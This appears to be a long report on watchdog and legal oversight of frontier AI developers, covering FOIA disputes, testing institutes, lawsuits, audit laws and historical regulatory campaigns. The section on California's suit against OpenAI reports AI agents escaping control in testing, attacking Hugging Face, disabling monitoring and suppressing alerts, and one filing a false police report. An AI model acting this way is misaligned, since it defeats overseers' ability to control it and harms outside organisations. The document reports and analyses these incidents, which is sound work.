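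The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already gone to court. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reported that the group filed a FOIA request on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It sued before the usual 20 working days had passed, possibly because agencies have only ten days to decide whether to fast-track a request, and requesters can sue over that decision. Allen (2026) described the suit on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items, including the framework's text and the legal authority for it.

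On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite an agreement reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records, an index Protect Democracy posted online. It lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claimed three exemptions for that document: classified information, information that another law protects, and internal deliberation.

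The claim that the material is deliberative looks weak. That exemption mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision, and US courts have long held that agencies can't use it to hide rules they have adopted. If officials showed the same text to companies, it is also hard to call internal. The claim that the material is classified will be much harder to beat, because judges rarely question such claims. But the spokesperson's remark suggests that at least some of the material was unclassified, and the government would have to release any part that no exemption covers.

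The request was still worth making because outsiders now know the framework's title, date and length, and which legal arguments the government relies on to withhold it. The letter required far fewer resources and brought together groups that rarely cooperate, but it has not led to the release of a document.

#### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI has announced testing agreements with five developers, first Anthropic and OpenAI, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The announcements describe the work in general terms, but the public can't tell from them who decides what CAISI may publish or what happens if a test finds a serious danger.

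Hindustan Times reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials told CAISI to remove the May announcement. In June they also told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented Trump's order. CAISI continued to test models internally. Investigators should archive public bodies' web pages as carefully as they archive companies' safety frameworks.

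### The UK institute's access and independence

Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute anything close to pre-release access. The institute had no legal power to require it. By the end of 2024, however, the institute and its US counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

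Anyone can check for this kind of problem by listing each developer's major releases and seeing whether their system cards mention the institute. A freedom-of-information request can fill some of the gaps. The department would probably withhold test results as commercially confidential, but would find it harder to justify withholding the date the institute received each model or the number of models it requested but never received.

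The department that runs the institute also wants developers to invest in Britain. In February 2025 it changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, and in the same statement announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. This does not show that the institute has ever softened a finding, but an investigator could check by requesting any messages in which officials responsible for such partnerships commented on the institute's draft reports.

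### When secrecy is the price of access

Testing institutes have good reasons to keep some secrets. CAISI and the UK institute depend on developers' consent, and if details of a developer's unreleased model or unfixed security flaw appeared in the press, that developer and others might refuse consent in future. Publishing the test questions would also let companies train their models to pass.

This reasoning applies to weights, test questions and unfixed flaws, but it is much less convincing for a review's criteria, its legal authority or the names of its participants. CAISI published assessments while it had agreements with developers, so some publication is clearly compatible with access. Hindustan Times reports that security officials asked for the halt, and that companies including OpenAI stressed CAISI's importance to the administration. An institute could at least publish its standard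 agreement and name each model it tested once the developer has released it.

Stein and colleagues recommend that regulators guarantee public bodies access by law, which would give developers less room to bargain over confidentiality but would not guarantee openness. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the social network X had to send the European Commission a report on the risks of its platform. A journalist asked for the full report, and the Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests and an ongoing investigation. In May 2026, after an inquiry lasting about 20 months, the European Ombudsman confirmed that this was maladministration, because the Commission had relied on a general presumption of secrecy instead of assessing the report itself. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* that the Commission did not follow the Ombudsman's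 recommendation to reconsider. The journalist could have challenged the refusal in the EU's General Court, whose rulings bind the Commission, but the two-month deadline had passed long before the Ombudsman reached her decision.

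## Getting findings acted on

The European Ombudsman sided with the journalist who asked for X's risk report, but the journalist still did not get it. Watchdogs often have this problem because they depend on others to act on their findings. Those others can be the company, a customer, an official, a judge or a legislator, and they differ a lot in what evidence they need and how fast they act.

### Six routes and what each needs

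| Route | Who can start it | What they need | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company correction | Anyone | A flaw the company can reproduce | Days to weeks |
| Press | Anyone, if an editor agrees | Facts that survive the company's reply | Days to months |
| Customers and investors | Buyers and shareholders | A risk to their own money or liability | Weeks to a year |
| Regulator | Anyone can complain, but the agency decides | Enough to justify an inquiry | Months to years |
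| Court | Someone with a legal claim | Evidence a judge will admit | Days for an emergency order, years for a judgment |
| Legislature | A legislator, often at a group's urging | A problem that existing law misses | One session or more |

A company can fix a flaw quickly because it doesn't have to wait for a ruling. It is less likely to publish a missing risk assessment, since publishing one late could look like an admission that it broke the law.

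Investors become more interested in safety findings when a company wants to sell shares. Anthropic has filed to do so and warned in its registration statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors can sue over false statements in these filings, so a contradiction between a company's system card and its prospectus could worry its lawyers more than a press release would. Shareholders of listed companies can also propose resolutions, but the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold enough votes to defeat them.

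Regulators can move quickly after an event that has already made national news, but a complaint about a missing paragraph in a system card doesn't have that public pressure behind it. Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026 over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. About two months later, the attorney general sued under the state's trade-practices law.

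Courts can be faster still when one person faces a specific danger. On 9 April 2026 a woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) gives a hearing date four days later. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the man's account to stay blocked. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI's safety system had flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, but a human reviewer restored it the next day. The order also placed almost no burden on OpenAI, and a judge would want far more evidence before ordering a company to stop training models.

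A group that has no legal claim of its own can supply lawyers to someone who has one. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project is one of the lawyers on the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which accuses OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition.

Legislation is slow, but a law can apply to every developer at once. California enacted SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. Connecticut followed in May 2026 with a law that includes whistleblower protections for people who work on frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies can try to block these laws in court. Faegre Drinker reports that a judge barred Colorado from acting on alleged violations of its AI law while xAI's request for an injunction was pending. When xAI challenged California's law on disclosing training data, the Open Markets Institute,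 an advocacy group, joined a brief asking the Ninth Circuit to let the law stand. Groups that campaign for a law may therefore also have to budget for defending it.

### Whether outside groups can sue or complain

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so outside groups cannot collect them. Employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for making a protected report.

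California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, may offer another way to sue. California courts have let plaintiffs use a breach of another law as the "unlawful" practice, even when that law gives private parties no right to sue. Since 2004, however, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission, although time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

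A watchdog that spent hundreds of hours warning people about a broken safety commitment could try this argument, so it should keep timesheets. It could win an injunction, but not civil penalties. A developer would reply that the Legislature deliberately left enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a point no court appears to have settled.

Four advocacy groups are already using the UCL in a much broader case. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Elon Musk's AI business. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the companies to halt further development.

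Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with press reports of misbehaving AI agents, including one that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The companies can hardly deny these statements, but a forecast of disaster doesn't show that a particular business practice is illegal. The plaintiffs also have to show what they themselves lost.

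The European Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models, but the EU's AI Act gives the formal right to complain about them only to "downstream providers", which build their own AI systems on a developer's model. A nonprofit watchdog might qualify by offering a chatbot built on the model, or it could help an affected start-up complain. The complaint must describe the facts and identify the provisions the developer allegedly broke. The watchdog can also take its evidence to the Commission's panel of independent scientists, which can formally alert the AI Office to a model's risks.

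The Act gives a broader right to complain about AI systems, the products built on models. Any person or organisation can complain about a system to a national market surveillance authority. The Act itself sets no deadline for answering complaints about models or systems.

### A test for influence

Groups often claim credit when a company or government acts after one of their reports, and sometimes they deserve it. Four questions help check whether they do.

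1. What changed? The answer should be a dated decision, such as a withdrawn plan or a new disclosure rule. "Raised awareness" is too vague to test.
2. Did the change follow the finding? If officials were already working on it, the report may at most have sped it up.
3. Do the decision-makers cite the finding? The best trace is a detail that appeared nowhere else, such as an unusual phrase or a copied mistake.
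4. What else could explain the change? Lawsuits, scandals, elections and money are the usual candidates.

A lack of citations is only weak evidence against influence. A prosecutor who gets a useful tip will usually subpoena documents that show the same facts, because they hold up better in court, and the complaint will then cite those documents rather than the tip.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

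In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders sent California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

The petitioners argued that a charity holds its assets in trust for its stated purpose. OpenAI's founding certificate had declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. The petitioners wrote that OpenAI's 2019 transfer of its staff and technology to a for-profit company was technically acceptable because the nonprofit's board kept control of the company. The new plan would end that control. They added that control had failed in practice in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and people with a financial interest in OpenAI got the decision reversed.

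Later in April, a separate group that included former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the plan. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. On 28 October, Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring.

| What the petition demanded | What happened | Outcome |
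|---|---|---|
| An investigation and a lawsuit | Bonta's office investigated and negotiated, but did not sue to stop the restructuring | Partly granted |
| A halt to the restructuring until the misuse of charitable assets was dealt with | OpenAI dropped the original plan and restructured almost six months later on new terms | Partly granted |
| Full accounting for the charity's assets, and protection of their value | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares later | Disputed |
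| Transfer of the assets to a separate nonprofit with an independent board | OpenAI's own foundation kept them, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board | Refused |

The dispute over value is hard to settle because it depends on how likely OpenAI was to earn enough to exceed its old caps on investors' profits. Anything above those caps would have gone to the nonprofit, but the restructuring removed them. The petitioners calculated that under the old arrangement the nonprofit would get no profits for years, and then no more than 2% for the foreseeable future. 26% of the company looks generous compared with that, but less so if profits would eventually have exceeded the caps.

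The attorneys general also obtained safety terms that were not among the petition's main demands. The foundation appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

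The campaign does fairly well on the test. OpenAI dropped its plan 26 days after the petition and said it did so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. That is a direct acknowledgement, although OpenAI had a reason to prefer this account to one that credited Musk, who was suing to stop the same plan.

Musk's lawsuit is the main rival explanation. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring immediately but offered an early trial. Law360 lists briefs from the advocacy group Encode and from Jennings among the filings. Jennings filed hers in December 2024, so at least one of the two officials was involved more than three months before the petition. OpenAI also needed to avoid a long fight with the attorneys general, because SoftBank could reduce its planned investment by as much as $10 billion if the company had not restructured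 by the end of 2025.

The groups probably helped to keep the nonprofit in control, but the attorneys general had the power to compel OpenAI to act. The evidence that the groups influenced the safety terms is weaker. Bonta and Jennings had written to OpenAI in September 2025 about deaths linked to its chatbot, and their concern could explain those terms without any petition. The petitioners also got a stronger version of the nonprofit control that they said had failed in 2023, rather than the independence they considered essential.

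### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. One of the two named defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, which he and Jennings had kept in charge of the company a year earlier. Reuters reports that this is the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

#### The legal claims

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Under the UCL, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. A public nuisance harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as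 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

Relying on the UCL makes sense even if Bonta also thinks OpenAI broke SB 53. Courts have interpreted the UCL for decades, while SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. SB 53 provides for penalties, but Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He could still try to argue within the UCL claim that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice.

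The penalties are harder to compare. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 losses of control mentioned in the complaint, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. But California courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

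#### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence in California's complaint comes from OpenAI. In the introduction, the state says that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its November research, which found that more capable models were harder to supervise.

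The state got less from its own investigation. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, though IBTimes UK says October. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's public statements therefore matter more to the case for now, and a watchdog that has archived them could help the state's lawyers.

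The complaint's introduction credits OpenAI and "third parties" with identifying further attacks by the company's agents, but it doesn't name a watchdog. Some of these third parties may be independent researchers, since Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed certain incidents only after such researchers had found them. The complaint puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack at about 700, the same as METR's count. But OpenAI also published a report on the attack, so the number doesn't show whose work the state used.

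The state's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles the Midas Project's earlier argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. The similarity is weak evidence that watchdogs influenced the allegations, because a lawyer who read OpenAI's policies after the attack could easily have reached the same conclusion.

Applying the four questions turns up little evidence that watchdogs caused the lawsuit. The state sued after several outside reports, but OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which would probably have drawn Bonta's attention anyway. Several other attorneys general were investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, and eight states had sued the company in October over ChatGPT's effects on users. Outside researchers may deserve more credit for how long the list of incidents is.

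#### OpenAI's reply

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He added that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

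The point about other labs could help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care by the standards of the industry. It is much less useful against the claim about misleading statements, because that claim depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was true. OpenAI's disclosures since July are relevant to whether a court needs to order changes, but they can't show that its earlier assurances were accurate. If companies see regulators build cases from voluntary disclosures, they may also disclose less unless the law requires it.

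### Laws and pledges that call for outside audits

An audit law would make investigators less dependent on the information companies volunteer. For a nonprofit, the most important terms in such a law are who can audit, who chooses and pays the auditor, and who can read the report.

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring outside audits from 2028 under SB 315. Nonprofits that want to do these audits have until then to build the necessary staff and security. This will be difficult for groups that have so far only analysed public documents.

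California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies, which could include nonprofits, to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but a lax certifier could have weakened the claims of people harmed by a model it certified. The certifying bodies would have reported annually to the Legislature and the Attorney General.

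AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to register with the state before doing AI audits required by state law. It would also have restricted auditors' financial ties to the companies they audit and let people report misconduct by auditors. A nonprofit that takes no money from developers could meet such conditions more easily than a consultancy. The audit report would have gone to the company, with no general duty to publish it. Bills can change a great deal before they pass, so anyone hoping to qualify as an auditor would need to check the final text and whether the governor signed it.

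#### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, along with Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House accord in September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign. Under the accord, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, each company is supposed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

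The accord doesn't exclude nonprofits, and OpenAI already cites its agreements with METR, Apollo Research and others as part of its compliance. But the company being audited picks the auditor, as in Gujarat under the old rules, and the accord doesn't define "independent" or set any qualifications, so a company could choose a friendly consultancy. The signatories will also meet to set the standards for their own industry.

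The accord does not require auditors to publish their findings. The findings go to the board's committee, and the public learns only what the company or the auditor's contract allows. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

Mowshowitz still expects companies to follow the accord, because its demands are basic and plainly worthwhile. He is less confident that a board committee will do much. OpenAI had one before the Hugging Face attack, and in his view it was either kept uninformed or failed to act. The settlement with the attorneys general gave this same committee power over model releases, but that power may be of little use against agents that escape during testing, before a model is released.

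#### Federal bills

Reuters reports that some members of Congress are proposing to require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. An earlier proposal, the VET AI Act, would have the government write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. These guidelines could help small nonprofits show that their methods are sound, but would not require developers to give evaluators access.

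Congress could also make outside audits less likely. Mowshowitz sees signs of another attempt to pass a moratorium on state AI laws before the new Congress takes office in January 2027. If the moratorium passed and covered Illinois, it could block SB 315 before the first audit.

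## What past advocacy audits changed

Most investigations of frontier developers are less than two years old, so it is too early to say whether anything they changed will last. Campaigners in other fields have been investigating regulators and companies for much longer, and the effects of some of their investigations can be traced over decades.

### Seven students at the Federal Trade Commission

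In the summer of 1968 Ralph Nader, a lawyer known for attacking unsafe cars, sent seven law students and recent graduates to find out how well the FTC was protecting consumers. They were unpaid and had no legal powers. Cox, Fellmeth and Schulz write in *The Consumer and the Federal Trade Commission* (1969) that the team started with earlier studies of the agency, then did 40 interviews inside it and 25 outside. They left out antitrust, which they admitted was an equally important part of the FTC's work.

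The FTC allowed interviews at first. But its chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, threw the project's director, John Schulz, out of his office and barred further interviews that Dixon hadn't cleared, according to The Pop History Dig's *Nader's Raiders*. Cox and colleagues asked for the full text of the FTC's advice to trade associations. They got one opinion, and only because the association had already printed it in its journal. Kenneth Culp Davis, a leading scholar of administrative law, had spent more than a year asking to see files on merger clearances. At one point he cut his request to three cases, but the FTC offered him only summaries. The team recorded these refusals and made secrecy one of its main findings.

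The students found that the FTC waited for complaints to arrive by post instead of looking for fraud itself. It spent much of its time on trivial cases and took years to finish them. It had also come to rely on businesses' promises to stop, and it rarely checked whether they did.

Some of the best evidence came from comparing the FTC's statements with its record. In 1967 it told Congress that it couldn't propose a law on product warranties because it lacked precise information. But it had been investigating car warranties since 1965, and its staff later produced a 250-page report on them.

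In another example, the FTC knew for about thirty years that odometers overstated the distance a car had travelled, which benefited car makers and rental companies. The manufacturers claimed that an odometer could not be adjusted separately from the speedometer. Cox and colleagues point out that the two work by different mechanisms, as any mechanical engineer would have known, but the FTC had no engineers. An AI overseer without technical staff could be similarly fooled.

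The team blamed many of these failures on political hiring. Only about 40 of the FTC's nearly 500 lawyers were Republicans, and several senior officials owed their jobs to Democratic politicians. The students alleged that the FTC had opened an office in the small city of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to give a job to a friend of Joe Evins, the congressman whose subcommittee controlled its budget. The agency had no office in Detroit or Philadelphia. The team called for a budget eight or nine times as large, power to seek quick court orders against fraud, and Dixon's departure.

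Ernest Gellhorn, a law professor, reviewed the report later that year in *Cox, Fellmeth, Schulz* (1969). He judged the statistics generally reliable and the case persuasive, but complained that the conclusions "tend to outrun the evidence". The students had condemned the FTC's whole performance after examining only part of it. The agency's other work included a 1966 order to end a 13-year price-fixing conspiracy over the antibiotic tetracycline.

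Gellhorn also found smaller faults that made the report easier to attack. The students wrote that the FTC had three black lawyers when it had five, and they suggested that officials from small towns couldn't understand city consumers. Dixon published a lengthy rebuttal, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Tricks of the Trade*. A wrong headcount doesn't undermine the finding about odometers, but it lets an agency discuss the error instead of the finding.

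### The lawyers' review

In April 1969, three months after the students published, President Nixon asked the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, to appraise the FTC. The ABA appointed a commission of 16 lawyers, law professors and economists. Its report appears in the record of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Miles W. Kirkpatrick* (1970).

The commission had far better access than the students. It met all five FTC commissioners, three former commissioners and ten senior staff, and interviewed about 30 more employees. It also had a conflict of interest, since several members represented clients with cases before the FTC. They might have preferred a weak agency, but they recommended a stronger one, which makes their criticism more believable. (More enforcement also means more work for lawyers.)

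The ABA commission largely agreed with the students. It found that almost every kind of FTC activity had declined during the 1960s while the agency's budget and staff grew. It recommended clear priorities, teams to fight consumer fraud in large cities, and the power to seek preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that stop a practice while a case continues. The commission wrote that if the FTC did not change, there would be "no substantial purpose to be served by its continued existence".

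The students' work was probably a major reason for this review. Gellhorn thought the review seemed to be a by-product of it, and the ABA commission cited their report. The White House had a copy, now in Nixon's presidential library. But Nixon, a Republican, also had a political reason to want a review of an agency run by a Democrat. Edward Cox, who co-wrote the report, married Nixon's daughter Tricia in 1971, so the students may have had better access to the president than most watchdogs.

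### Reform and backlash

Nixon replaced Dixon as chairman with Caspar Weinberger, though Dixon remained a commissioner. In 1970, Nixon appointed Miles Kirkpatrick, who had led the ABA's review, as the next chairman. Robert Pitofsky, the review's counsel, later ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau and eventually became chairman, according to the agency's history page. At Kirkpatrick's confirmation hearing, Warren Magnuson, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, credited Weinberger with removing some incompetent staff, hiring better ones and setting up an office to choose priorities.

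Congress then gave the FTC more power. From 1973 the agency could seek preliminary injunctions, which both the students and the ABA had wanted. The Magnuson-Moss Act, which took effect in 1975, confirmed that the FTC could write consumer-protection rules for entire industries.

Michael Pertschuk, a former Senate aide and consumer advocate, became FTC chairman in 1977. The following year, after petitions from parents, teachers and doctors, the FTC considered banning television advertising aimed at young children, along with some advertising of sugary food to older ones. Pertschuk (1981), in *Stoning the National Nanny*, recalls expecting few politicians to side with junk-food advertisers against children. Then the Washington Post, a liberal newspaper he might have counted on, wrote that the plan would turn the FTC into a "great national nanny", which let opponents present the plan as an attack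 on parents' authority.

In autumn 1979 a Senate committee held seven days of hearings at which companies and trade associations complained about the FTC. Nader advised Pertschuk to talk about the people businesses had harmed, because answering each charge would only make him look defensive. Pertschuk writes that the committee had stopped listening by the time he told the senators about a widow who bought an expensive casket for her husband's cremation because a funeral director falsely claimed that the law required it.

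The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 barred the FTC from basing new advertising rules on unfairness. That undercut the agency's plan for rules on children's television advertising, which it abandoned the next year. The Act also let Congress veto FTC rules. Congress vetoed a used-car rule in 1982, but the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983.

Pertschuk is not a neutral witness, but he admits that some of the FTC's proposals were too broad and that he neglected the members of Congress who controlled its money. The students had criticised Dixon for being too eager to please those same members. Their criticism was fair, but an agency that ignores its funders can lose its powers. Anyone who persuades an AI overseer to act more boldly may have to defend the overseer in the legislature for years.

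Some of the reform lasted. The FTC kept its power to seek injunctions and most of its power to make rules, and in 1984 it began requiring funeral homes to give customers itemised prices. But fifty years after the students' report, Nader called the agency "largely moribund", according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Nader Says FTC Remains Largely Moribund Sluggish Frightened Alleged Watchdog*.

### Earlier studies that changed little

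Others had found these problems before the students did. In a 1924 study of the FTC, Gerard Henderson criticised the agency's preoccupation with trivial matters, which he blamed on a lack of planning. A federal commission under former president Herbert Hoover made much the same complaint in 1949. In 1964 Carl Auerbach, a law professor who later sat on the ABA commission, documented the lack of priorities in detail and proposed ways to fix it. The ABA commission wrote that the FTC had generally ignored the solutions proposed in earlier studies.

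Henderson's diagnosis seems to have been sound, since later investigators kept confirming it. His report could have been more accurate than the students' and still have had less influence.

The FTC once adopted a recommendation with little effect. In 1960 the federal Bureau of the Budget advised it to create a staff that would find the worst problems in the economy and decide where to concentrate. The FTC opened an Office of Program Review with one officer, an economist and a secretary. The ABA commission found no sign that the office had ever produced a statement of the agency's long-term goals. When the officer died, the FTC did not replace him for almost a year. A watchdog that counted the new office as a success in 1960 would have been wrong, so watchdogs have reason to check a reform's staff, money and decisions again after a few years.

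The students presented their findings differently, avoiding the usual law-review article, which in their view ended with a proposal to rearrange the organisation chart. They named officials and described their political connections, which Gellhorn thought nobody had done so openly before. This probably helped them get attention, but they also published when consumer protection was becoming popular and a new president was taking office. Henderson had neither advantage, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the students' style mattered.

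### AIDS activists at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. By 1988 it had approved only one drug that acted against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and many patients expected to die before it approved another. ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), a protest group founded in New York in 1987, set out to learn why approval took so long.

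ACT UP's members had no inside access, so they taught themselves, as Steven Epstein describes in his history *Impure Science* (1996). Iris Long, a chemist who had worked in the drug industry, explained how drug trials worked. Mark Harrington, who had no scientific training, compiled a long glossary of the terms he needed to understand the FDA. The group wrote its members a handbook on the approval process, so protesters could explain in detail what they wanted changed.

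On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland and disrupted its work for the day. Police arrested more than 170 of them. ACT UP wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster, admit a wider range of patients to trials and stop giving some dying people a placebo.

Eight days after the demonstration, the FDA announced that it could approve drugs for life-threatening illnesses after fewer trials. The protest probably did not prompt the new rules, because Vice President George Bush's task force on deregulation had already asked for faster approval, and officials could hardly have written the rules in a week. The protest may still have added urgency or affected the date of the announcement.

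ACT UP has a better claim to credit for a later change in access to experimental drugs. ACT UP/New York's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), presented at an international AIDS conference that June, set out 12 principles for testing drugs, new trial designs and a list of research priorities. The group also proposed a "parallel track", which would let patients who couldn't join a trial take an experimental drug while the trial continued. Jim Eigo, an ACT UP member, had been pressing officials to adopt the idea, and Anthony Fauci, who led the government's main AIDS research institute, endorsed it in June 1989. A manufacturer began giving patients the drug ddI on similar terms that autumn, and the government published a formal policy in 1992.

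#### Seats on committees

Epstein argues that the activists gained influence partly because they learned to argue in scientific terms and partly because researchers needed patients to join trials. Some scientists already agreed that strict trials excluded too many people, so the activists had allies in an existing debate. By 1990 the activists were attending meetings of the government's network of AIDS trials, and they soon had seats on its committees, so they could object to a trial's design before it started.

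This caused resentment within ACT UP. Most of the treatment specialists were educated white men, and some other members thought the specialists had grown too close to officials and neglected women and poorer patients. In 1991 some members proposed a six-month halt to meetings with the government. The proposal failed, but in early 1992 many of the specialists left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Epstein describes a new division between activists who had become experts and those who hadn't. Watchdogs whose staff learn enough to advise AI developers or testing institutes could split in the same way.

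Faster approval also meant that doctors knew less about the drugs. The FDA had begun to accept a rise in the number of certain immune cells as evidence that a drug worked. In 1993 a large European trial found that early treatment with AZT, the first approved HIV drug, raised these cell counts but did not help patients live longer. The following year TAG asked the FDA for a larger trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before approving it. Other activists were furious that a group descended from ACT UP wanted to slow approval down. TAG's position was reasonable given the AZT results, but the others were also right that a long trial would come too late for some patients. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995.

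### The review of AIDS research at the National Institutes of Health

By 1992 the activists had become less sure that slow approval was the main problem. In *AIDS Research at the NIH*, Gonsalves and Harrington (1992) examined the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research. They described in the introduction how activists had worked backwards from drug approval to trial design and then to the science itself. They acknowledged some useful reforms but wrote that "it often seems that all these accomplishments go for naught" as HIV kept spreading. Faster approval could not help patients if researchers had few good drugs to test.

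Unlike Nader's students, Gonsalves and Harrington had help from the organisation they were examining. In their acknowledgments, they offered their "warmest thanks" to staff at the NIH's Office of AIDS Research, which was supposed to coordinate AIDS work across the separate institutes but had no real control over their budgets. Investigators often get their best help from an office that is losing an internal dispute. The staff stood to gain from a recommendation to strengthen their office, which is a reason to check what they supplied but not to dismiss it.

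Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20* reproduces the audit's main findings. The AIDS budget was $45 million below what the institutes' directors had requested, which left more than a hundred new or expanded projects unfunded. At the institute Fauci led, the pool of grants for basic AIDS research had shrunk by half in 1992. The audit recommended that Congress double the entire NIH budget to $16 billion and raise AIDS spending to $1.6 billion. It also recommended that the director of the Office of AIDS Research be able to move money and programmes between institutes.

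A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, had recently reviewed the same programme with far greater resources. It decided not to evaluate the research agenda in detail because, according to its report (National Academy Press), this would have required experts from many fields and more time than it had. TAG attempted a harder question with only two writers. They could do so partly because they didn't need agreement from every discipline, but for the same reason their choice of priorities had less scientific authority.

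The Treatment Action Group (TAG) presented the review at an AIDS conference in Amsterdam in July 1992 and followed it that December with *Reforming the NIH AIDS Research Program*. In June 1993 President Clinton signed the NIH Revitalization Act, which gave the Office of AIDS Research authority to plan AIDS research across the institutes and control its budget.

The match between TAG's central recommendation and the law is good evidence of influence, especially as Congress acted within a year. Congress may also have drawn on the Institute of Medicine, which had been asked to examine how the NIH organised and managed this research. Clinton's election also helped, because the new administration was more willing to expand AIDS programmes.

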